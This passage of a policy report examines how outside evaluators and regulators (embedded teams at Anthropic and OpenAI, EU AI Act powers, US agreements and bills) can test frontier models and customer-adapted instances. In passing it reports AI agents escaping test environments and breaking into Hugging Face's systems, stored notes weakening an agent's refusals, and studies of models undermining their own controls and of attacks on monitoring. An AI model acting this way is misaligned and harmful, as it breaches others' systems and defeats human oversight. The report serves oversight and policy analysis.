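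Such restrictions don't necessarily make the findings unreliable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR stated that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

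An investigation later that summer had tighter limits. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days there. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

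Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach. They report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public.

The three researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged in their report were much less reliable than human researchers and had much worse judgment. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An evaluator with a few days to examine months of an adapted instance's history would face the same problem.

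The investigators could read records of what the agents had done, but the ban on querying the model kept them from restarting the main model from a chosen point to see whether it would act differently. They had much of the history of real use, which evaluators of base models usually lack, but a proper test of an adapted instance also requires access to the model.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the breach, which arose much earlier in development. It also pointed out that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model. It proposed embedding outside evaluators in the company with the same access as employees.

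### What METR can reach at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the offer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report.

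A few days before Anthropic announced its terms with METR, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Under the announced terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute a redaction in public without revealing what was removed.

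METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

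Press accounts differ on customer data. Reuters' longer report says that customer data will remain "off limits", along with legally privileged information and model architecture. A shorter version carried by CNA and a report by UA.News mention customer data only as something Anthropic can have redacted. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can deny evaluators access to its customer databases and also remove customer data from other files.

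On the stricter reading, METR can't examine a customer's adaptation state at all. On the looser one, its staff might see some of it while reading internal records, but that would be much less access than being allowed to load a customer's memories into a model and test the result. None of these accounts describes such a test.

Even with employee-level access, an outside evaluator can reach only what the developer's employees can. Anthropic's staff cannot enter the Amazon accounts where Bedrock customers run Claude, so a METR researcher at Anthropic can't reach those customers' instances either.

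### What OpenAI's assessors can reach

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, a voluntary agreement among AI companies. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, including model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems.

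Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their investigation into whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI.

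METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The scope of a second METR assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, had not yet been agreed.

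Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. The arrangement is closer to specialist help than to an outside audit.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar faults. It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as raw reasoning, selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It says this access is not comparable to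 an employee's.

The materials Transluce lists do not include customers' memories, fine-tuned models or conversations. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so customers' adapted instances are outside their stated focus.

Apollo's work on internal use may come closest to testing adapted instances. OpenAI's staff presumably run agents with tools, instructions and stored notes. These agents are adapted instances, and OpenAI itself holds their parts. If Apollo can examine them, it could learn how accumulated state affects behaviour without accessing any customer's data. The results would apply only loosely to a hospital or a law firm, where the work and the instructions are different.

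### How much control the developer keeps

An evaluator depends on the developer's cooperation to the extent that the developer alone can decide who tests, what they examine, which tools and materials they use, how long they have, what they publish, and whether the work continues. The table compares four arrangements on these points.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Hugging Face investigation |
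|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each staff member | OpenAI invited the researchers |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed areas | OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | Seven agreed questions |
| Tools and materials | Internal systems, roughly as for the company's risk teams | Agreed models and records; approved employees | Selected models and records; some of its own tools | No queries to the main model |
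| Time | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks | Six days |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI could redact anything not public |

The short pilots at OpenAI will end unless the company agrees to extend or replace them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader access but have not settled the details. Anthropic's arrangement looks more durable, but METR's staff work on Anthropic's equipment inside its offices. If Anthropic withdrew its consent, a right to publish would let METR object but would not restore its access.

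Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the equipment. METR's *Featured Research* says METR also takes no compensation for its evaluations, while developers have provided access and model usage. An unpaid evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### The reasons for limits and the objections

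Developers have good reasons to restrict some of this access. Anthropic says that publishing all its safety information could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details, such as its computing resources and training methods. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators with grey-box access could work out parts of a model's design, and that people who review several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Supervising visitors also takes employees' time.

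A short delay before publication can also be justified, because it protects the public when an evaluator has found a way around a safeguard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessment include time to fix problems before the findings appear.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of what visitors open, on-site reading rooms and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. These measures protect the developer's secrets but don't establish that customers have agreed to let an outsider see their data.

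Critics of OpenAI's programme object most to its control over conversations with staff. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that such interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also criticised the lack of access to Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's employees use. Apollo can publish what it learns in permitted conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

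OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Those are fair points about a first attempt, but Altman had promised employee-level access, and three former OpenAI safety researchers quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz regard the programme as a retreat from that promise. They say its structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

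Mother Jones goes further, arguing that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company under review has the final say on much of what investigators examine. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read its judgment with some care, but the restrictions the magazine describes largely match those the assessors have published.

Narrow access can still produce useful findings. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

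## European Union powers to evaluate models and where they stop

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce work inside AI companies by invitation, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a company that refuses. These powers come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act uses the word "provider" for a company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name.

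*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. This ranking is fair for base models. For a user's adapted instance, their reach depends largely on a few phrases that the legislation leaves undefined, and on whether the instance counts as a model or an AI system.

### From information requests to fines

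Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission can begin by requesting the technical documents a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. The Commission could probably use this power to ask how many customers fine-tune a model and whether the provider has tested the resulting models, though the article doesn't mention fine-tuning.

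The next step is an evaluation, which the European Commission's *Article 92* allows when the information already gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. Systemic risks come from the most capable models and can spread widely through the products built on them. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. The AI Office must first consult the Board, which represents the member states, and may discuss the provider's internal tests and safeguards with the provider before requesting access.

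Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious concern about it. The Commission may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers its own remedies, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, where it sees a risk of serious damage and early evidence of a breach, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings.

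The European Commission's *Article 101* backs these powers with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but *Article 101* applies the 3% ceiling to those cases too. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which matters when a provider cannot supply what the Commission requests.

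### What the Commission can ask a provider to open

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces that let software query a model, and through other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the details. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

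Article 2 of the regulation lets the Commission ask for internal access, source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It also covers "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The Commission may ask for all the access the provider's employees have, and more. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

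As written, this matches or exceeds the highest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. It is also much stronger than the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI's visitors could not query the main model. Under an Article 92 decision, OpenAI would have had to drop that restriction if it materially impeded the work.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This helps keep the developer from seeing the test questions and training its next model on them. The same power might apply to adapted instances. An assistant that saves notes about a tester's questions is recording the test, so the Commission could argue that the provider must stop it from saving them. This is an interpretation, since the regulation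 doesn't mention memory, but stopping the notes would prevent one way a test can alter the instance.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to test models. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the model's provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have recent agreements with developers. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, but a provider can object, and Christoph says qualified evaluators are scarce. He also cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

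### Whether model access reaches a user's instance

If the Commission relied on Article 92 to test one person's ChatGPT with two years of memories, or one bank's fine-tuned assistant, it would have to show that the instance is part of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", which is what the article lets it access. Under the Act's definition, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, a general-purpose AI model shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can go into a variety of downstream systems.

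The Act defines a general-purpose AI model, but applying that definition to adapted instances is a matter of interpretation. Memories, document indexes and instruction files don't fit the definition, since downstream systems add them to a model. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, supports this reading because it describes a model as a component that needs others, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

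Fine-tuned weights are a harder case because they may not be the provider's model. A fine-tuned version of GPT-5 still fits the definition of a model, since it can do many kinds of task. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models treat later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's life. When a customer uses OpenAI's fine-tuning service, OpenAI trains the model on its own machines, so the Commission could argue that the result is still OpenAI's model. The argument is weaker when the customer trains an adapter in another company's cloud, and weaker still when the customer downloads an open-weight model and trains it alone.

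The Commission could argue for a wider reading, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm that can spread "across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build on a model. Investigating such harm would be hard without looking at how customers change the model. But this mainly supports testing the model under realistic adaptation, and it doesn't make a customer's memory store part of the model.

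"System state" is the most promising phrase for access to users' real memories, but the implementing regulation doesn't define it. On a broad reading, it covers whatever the system loads when it answers, including a user's saved notes. The regulation allows access at least equal to employees', and some employees of a consumer AI company can presumably reach stored user data, which supports this reading. On a narrow reading, it covers only the state of the evaluator's own session, such as the text in the prompt, the model's internal activity and tool results.

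The narrow reading is probably right. The state in question exists "during interaction with the model", whereas a user's memories are stored in a database between conversations. An implementing regulation also cannot extend the law it implements, and Article 92 authorises the Commission only to set detailed arrangements and conditions for evaluations of models. If the Commission had meant to allow access to millions of people's stored conversations, the regulation would probably mention them.

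Control over the session would still be very useful. Evaluators could load memories they had written or a volunteer had provided, run a session, then change one note and run it again. Comparing the two runs would show how the model responds to accumulated state, although that state would not come from an instance the Commission had picked.

The provider may also be unable to read or reach what the Commission wants. Developers cannot enter the accounts where Amazon's customers run their models, and some customers hold encryption keys that nobody else has. The text contains no explicit exception for impossibility. It requires the provider to remove constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and it lists hosting infrastructure among the things the Commission can ask for. The Commission could therefore say that Anthropic must arrange access through its contract with Amazon.

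That demand looks reasonable for the base model but much weaker for a customer's adapter and notes. The provider must give access to its model, but nothing in Article 92 requires it to break another company's encryption or redesign its service to read customers' data. A fine would also require intent or negligence, and it would be odd to call a provider negligent for using an arrangement that protects its customers' secrets. A provider that moved data out of reach after receiving a request would have a much weaker defence.

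Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 apply to providers of general-purpose models, so the Commission can use them against a customer only if the customer has become a provider itself.

### When a customer becomes a provider

The Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative test for this. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if

*C*(modification) > ⅓ × *C*(original),

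where *C* is the computing work used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Customers of closed models usually don't know how much computing went into the original. In that case, for a model with systemic risk, the guidelines substitute one third of 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount above which the Act presumes that a model carries such a risk. The threshold is then about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

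Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (each number in the weights) for each token of text, and a low-rank adapter needs somewhat fewer. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 million tokens. The work is at most about

6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10⁷) = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or less than one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. To cross it, the firm would have to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens.

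Memories, indexes and instruction files add nothing to the compute total, however much they change the system, because writing them involves no training. The notes that weakened the programming agent's refusals would count as zero. The compute test is a sensible way to spare small companies the duties of a model developer, and compute is easier to measure than danger. But the test is nearly useless for finding the adapted instances that most need testing.

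### Powers over AI systems

An adapted instance fits better into the Act's other category, the AI system. Most AI systems are supervised by national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU rules. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office sole charge of AI systems built on a model from the same provider or corporate group. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated under its Digital Services Act.

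ChatGPT and Claude's consumer app fall into the first group, because OpenAI and Anthropic make both the model and the product. For these systems, the amended Article 75 and the new Article 75a give the AI Office powers that suit adapted instances much better than those in Article 92. The AI Office can order a company to provide access to its AI systems, explain them and preserve data. During an inspection, its officials can enter the company's premises in the Union, examine data on any medium and take copies. They can also question staff, a power the assessors at OpenAI wanted but lacked. If a company resists, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover.

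Read literally, an order for access to "their AI systems" could cover ChatGPT running with a particular user's memory, since OpenAI operates the product and stores the memory. This is also an interpretation, but it takes fewer steps than the argument from "system state" because the memory is plainly a component of the system. Inspectors may be at an office in Dublin while the data is on a server in the United States, though the Omnibus also allows remote inspections.

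The AI Office can use these powers only to enforce the Act, which sets few requirements for most assistants. It requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and it bans some practices, such as manipulation that causes significant harm. The Office could justify an order if it suspected that memory had led an assistant to manipulate a user, but probably not if it only wanted to learn how memories affect hacking skill.

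The duties are heavier for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide on credit. Article 74 gives authorities full access to the provider's documentation for these systems and to the data used to train and test them. Authorities can get source code only when they need it to check compliance and other methods have failed. The Omnibus amended Article 75 but not Article 74, and it postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

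Article 78, also unchanged, requires authorities to protect trade secrets and to request only data strictly necessary for the task. Data protection law separately limits access to personal memories.

Article 75a gives the AI Office no direct power over a customer that builds its own assistant on someone else's model. The Omnibus leaves such deployers (the Act's term for those who use AI systems in their work) to national authorities. Article 74 extends the general market surveillance powers to deployers, so a national authority can demand documents and data from them. If the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

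| Adapted instance | Supervisor of the system | Who has to give access | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer assistant from the model's own developer, with memory on its servers | AI Office, in most cases | Developer | The order must serve a duty or ban in the Act |
| Agents that a developer's staff use for their own work | AI Office, if the agents count as a system in service | Developer | Unclear when an internal tool counts |
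| Firm's assistant built on another company's model | National authority | Firm | Few duties unless the system is high-risk |
| Assistant that a private person assembles at home | National authority, for any commercial parts | Makers of those parts | The Act does not treat private users as deployers |

The second row matters because developers' own agents have caused some of the worst incidents. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt if they aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights, but this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. So Article 92 probably applies to a frontier model that a company uses in its own agents, even before the public can buy it.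 If the Commission asks for employee-level access, that access may include the agents' stored notes.

### The drug-discovery firm under the Act

The invented drug-discovery firm shows how these rules fit together.

The Commission could use its Article 92 powers on the developer of the base model. It could examine the weights, fine-tune a copy on published chemistry and load notes written by its own experts. This would produce a decent imitation of the firm's assistant, but without the firm's private results, which are the reason to test that particular assistant.

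The firm has not become a provider of a general-purpose model, because its adapter is far below the one-third threshold. It has built an AI system for its own use, so it is both the system's provider and its deployer. But another company made the model, so the AI Office has no exclusive competence and the firm answers to a national authority.

That authority may find that the Act doesn't apply to the assistant. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) points out that Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The base model doesn't qualify, since its developer sells it for every kind of work. The adapted assistant might qualify if the firm built it only to help chemists do research, because the text doesn't limit the exemption to non-commercial research. If the firm's staff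 also used the assistant to write marketing material or run the factory, the firm would struggle to meet the "solely" condition.

The Act may therefore leave out the kind of instance most likely to contain dangerous chemical knowledge. The drafters presumably wanted to keep regulators out of laboratories, which is sensible for most research, and other laws govern dangerous chemicals. But neither point helps an evaluator find out how much the assistant would help a thief.

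Even without the exemption, chemistry assistance isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The authority could ask the firm for documents and data, but the firm would have few duties to check them against. The authority has even less power over the memory company. Under Article 25, companies that supply components for high-risk systems must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs, and the Omnibus added fines for failing to do so. Since the assistant isn't high-risk, the memory company owes the firm only what their contract requires.

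The cloud host is in much the same position. If it also sells its own general-purpose model, the Commission can evaluate that model, but that power doesn't allow it to enter a customer's account. In practice, an evaluator would still need the firm's permission.

### What the Code of Practice asks

Providers of the most capable models also have duties that apply before the Commission intervenes. The July 2025 Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. According to Christoph, the Commission has told companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information.

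Signatories to the Code agree to have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they have made a real effort to find suitable evaluators and failed. The tests should match how people will probably use the model, including the tools and software around it. An evaluator could reasonably count a memory system as part of that software, but the Code doesn't entitle anyone to a customer's memories.

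After release, signatories must keep monitoring for systemic risks. They should give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its raw reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for models that are at least as safe as an earlier one. The Code suggests other methods, such as user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, and privacy-protecting analysis of inputs and outputs. A signatory that sells its own product built on the model should monitor the model as part of that product. This last commitment comes closest to covering adapted instances, but it leaves the monitoring to the developer.

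The Omnibus describes codes of practice as having limited legal effect, without even a presumption that a company following one complies with the Act. Article 55 of the Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing, but the specific commitment to use external experts comes from the Code. A company that hasn't signed the Code could try to show that its own testing was adequate. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, went a little beyond the Act's wording when she described the use of external experts as a duty under the Act in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

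### How the Commission had used its powers by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned model security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

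Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its letter "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" about an AI system, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading reply. For models, Article 91 doesn't distinguish optional requests from mandatory ones, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply. If the AI Office sent the letter under Article 91, the title probably didn't make an answer optional.

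The Commission's tone hardened after AI agents escaped their test environments. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) reports Virkkunen's remark that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

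On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had answered the first requests and filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission can't use an Article 91 request to get information the provider doesn't have, which is a good reason to move on to evaluations.

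The Commission doesn't appear to have done so by early December. The only actions that Mätzler, Mondaq and ECO describe are requests for information, not orders for access to a model, formal measures or fines. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and Virkkunen noted that requests for information always come first.

A ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission wrote to Google, Apple and Meta that day under the Digital Services Act rather than the new ban. People can now use an online tool to complain about systems within the AI Office's remit. A complaint about what one person's assistant produced could give the AI Office its first reason to order access to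 an instance as that person uses it.

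## Evaluation powers outside the European Union

The European Commission can order a provider to open its model for testing. By December 2026 neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had given any official a comparable power. Both rely on voluntary agreements and on older investigative powers that were not written for AI. Some American states also have reporting or audit laws.

These instruments differ in what they make a company do. A disclosure duty makes the company publish information or send it to an official. An audit duty makes it let an outsider check its practices. Model access lets the outsider test the base model, and instance access would let them test an adapted instance. A country can have strict disclosure and audit laws without any evaluator testing an adapted instance.

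| Instrument | Binding? | Furthest it reaches | Who has to open up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements (US) | No | A model, before and after release | Developers that signed |
| White House accord (US) | No | Audit of practices | Six companies |
| Federal Trade Commission demands (US) | Yes | Records, possibly the stored parts of an instance | Whoever holds them |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill only | Audit with access to the company's systems | The largest developers |
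| SB 53 (California) | Yes | Disclosure | Frontier developers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 2027 | Disclosure | Large frontier developers |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Audits from 2028 | Audit of practices | Developers the law covers |
| AISI's agreements (UK) | No | A model, before and after release | Developers that agree |
| Interim measures on generative AI (China) | Yes | A deployed service | Companies serving the public |

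### Federal testing by agreement

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements that CAISI, the federal testing centre, reached with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. They cover evaluation before release, assessment after deployment and joint research, and they allow testing in classified settings. Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older deals, so all five of the leading American developers now take part.

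"Assessment after deployment" is the part of the agreements that comes closest to covering adapted instances. But the agreements are with developers, so they don't cover notes held by a customer or a separate memory company.

No US statute requires a company to sign a testing agreement. The federal government came closest to compulsion in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators introduced in February 2026, would give it that standing, but a sponsor quoted in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes the resulting standards as voluntary.

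In June the president ordered a further voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests concern models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Because the text is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the framework covers models that customers have changed.

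The centre also has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. It has no permanent head, and in August Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A White House office recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that the White House will soften or hide findings to please the industry, while others think the closer tie could bring the centre more money.

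CAISI does have a test that would suit the drug-discovery firm's assistant. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI, which built DualChem with CAISI, ran it on about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered a question even when they had identified a possible harmful use.

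Running the same questions on the firm's assistant would give a direct comparison with the base model, but CAISI has no power to require this. The firm could be asked to run them itself, but an assistant that saves notes might store the questions, which Scale keeps private so that models can't learn them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection: controls that monitor models in training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by the board.

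The auditor or evaluator assesses safety practices, so the accord provides for an audit but leaves each company to negotiate access to its models. Monitoring during deployment could detect problems in adapted instances, but the company itself would do the monitoring. None of the four layers gives outsiders access to the memories stored in a customer's instance or to its fine-tuned weights.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as morally binding. A signatory that never hired an auditor would break no AI law, but it might still violate consumer protection law if it told the public that it had hired one. On 4 October the president also announced a federal task force, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so policy may change again early in 2027.

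### What the FRONTIER Act would open

The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and require checks on the larger ones. A "large" developer, one that has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, would have to pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough and to report at least every six months.

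Auditors and verifiers would get timely access to records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for their work. The developer could impose security rules, such as review on its premises. These rules would have to be narrowly tailored for verifiers, and the report would have to describe any material limit on access. A ban on querying the main model, like the one in the Hugging Face investigation, would be hard to defend under that wording.

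The word "systems" might cover some users' instances. OpenAI stores ChatGPT's memories, and a verifier could argue that it needs to test a sample of real accounts to judge how well OpenAI monitors risk. The access clauses don't mention customers' data, so they neither grant that access nor rule it out. The argument doesn't work for the drug-discovery firm, because the developer doesn't hold the firm's adapter or notes.

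Under the bill, enabling a new fine-tuning capability or adding a feature counts as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that opened a fine-tuning service, or perhaps introduced a much stronger memory, would then have to publish a report on it no later than the launch. Developers would therefore have to examine adaptation in general, but a customer's later training run would not create any new obligation.

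The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also counts fine-tuning that "the developer applies" to an earlier model. A very literal reading could make the drug-discovery firm a frontier developer, because its small training run builds on an enormous one. Under the more natural reading, only a developer's own work counts. Even under the literal reading, the firm would not need an audit, because it spends far less than $1 billion on AI, and it would not have to publish a launch report, because it doesn't supply the assistant to any third party.

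Another difficulty is that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. If an assistant's danger came mostly from the firm's notes and its planning program, the model's developer could invoke this exclusion. A verifier could answer that the model contributed by turning the notes into instructions a novice could follow.

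The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a separate emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. An order withdrawing a base model would also stop the hosted assistants built on it, so the government could shut down the firm's assistant without any right to examine it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to have tools it can use before a catastrophe is imminent.

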